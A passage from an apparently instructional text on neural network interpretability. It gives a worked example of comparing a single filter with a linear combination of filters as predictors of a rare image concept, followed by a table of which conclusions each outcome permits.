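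If the concept were rare, with only 40 test images, the same method might find 6 images that only the combination gets right and 3 that only the single filter gets right. The gap would be 7.5 points, with an interval from about −7 to 22. The researcher should report that the comparison is inconclusive.

### What each outcome allows a researcher to conclude

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
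| The gap is close to zero, with a narrow interval, after fitting the threshold and choosing the best filter by its own score | One filter predicts the concept about as well as a linear combination does on these images. Other filters may carry the concept too. |
| The interval for the gap is wide and includes zero | None. The concept needs more positive images. |
| The gap is positive, but random class labels produce an equally large gap at the same k | The extra weights may have memorised classes. The gap is not evidence about the encoding. |
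| The gain exceeds the control gain, stops after a few filters, and needs many more axes after rotation | A few filters together carry more information about the concept than the best one does. They may be noisy copies, subtypes, noise-cancelling filters or detectors of the background. |
| The gain exceeds the control gain, continues over dozens of filters, and needs even more axes after rotation | Information that helps to predict the concept is spread over many filters. Further tests must show whether it concerns the concept itself. |
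| The gain exceeds the control gain, and rotation leaves the curve unchanged | A linear probe can read the concept from the layer, but the number of filters it needs depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. |
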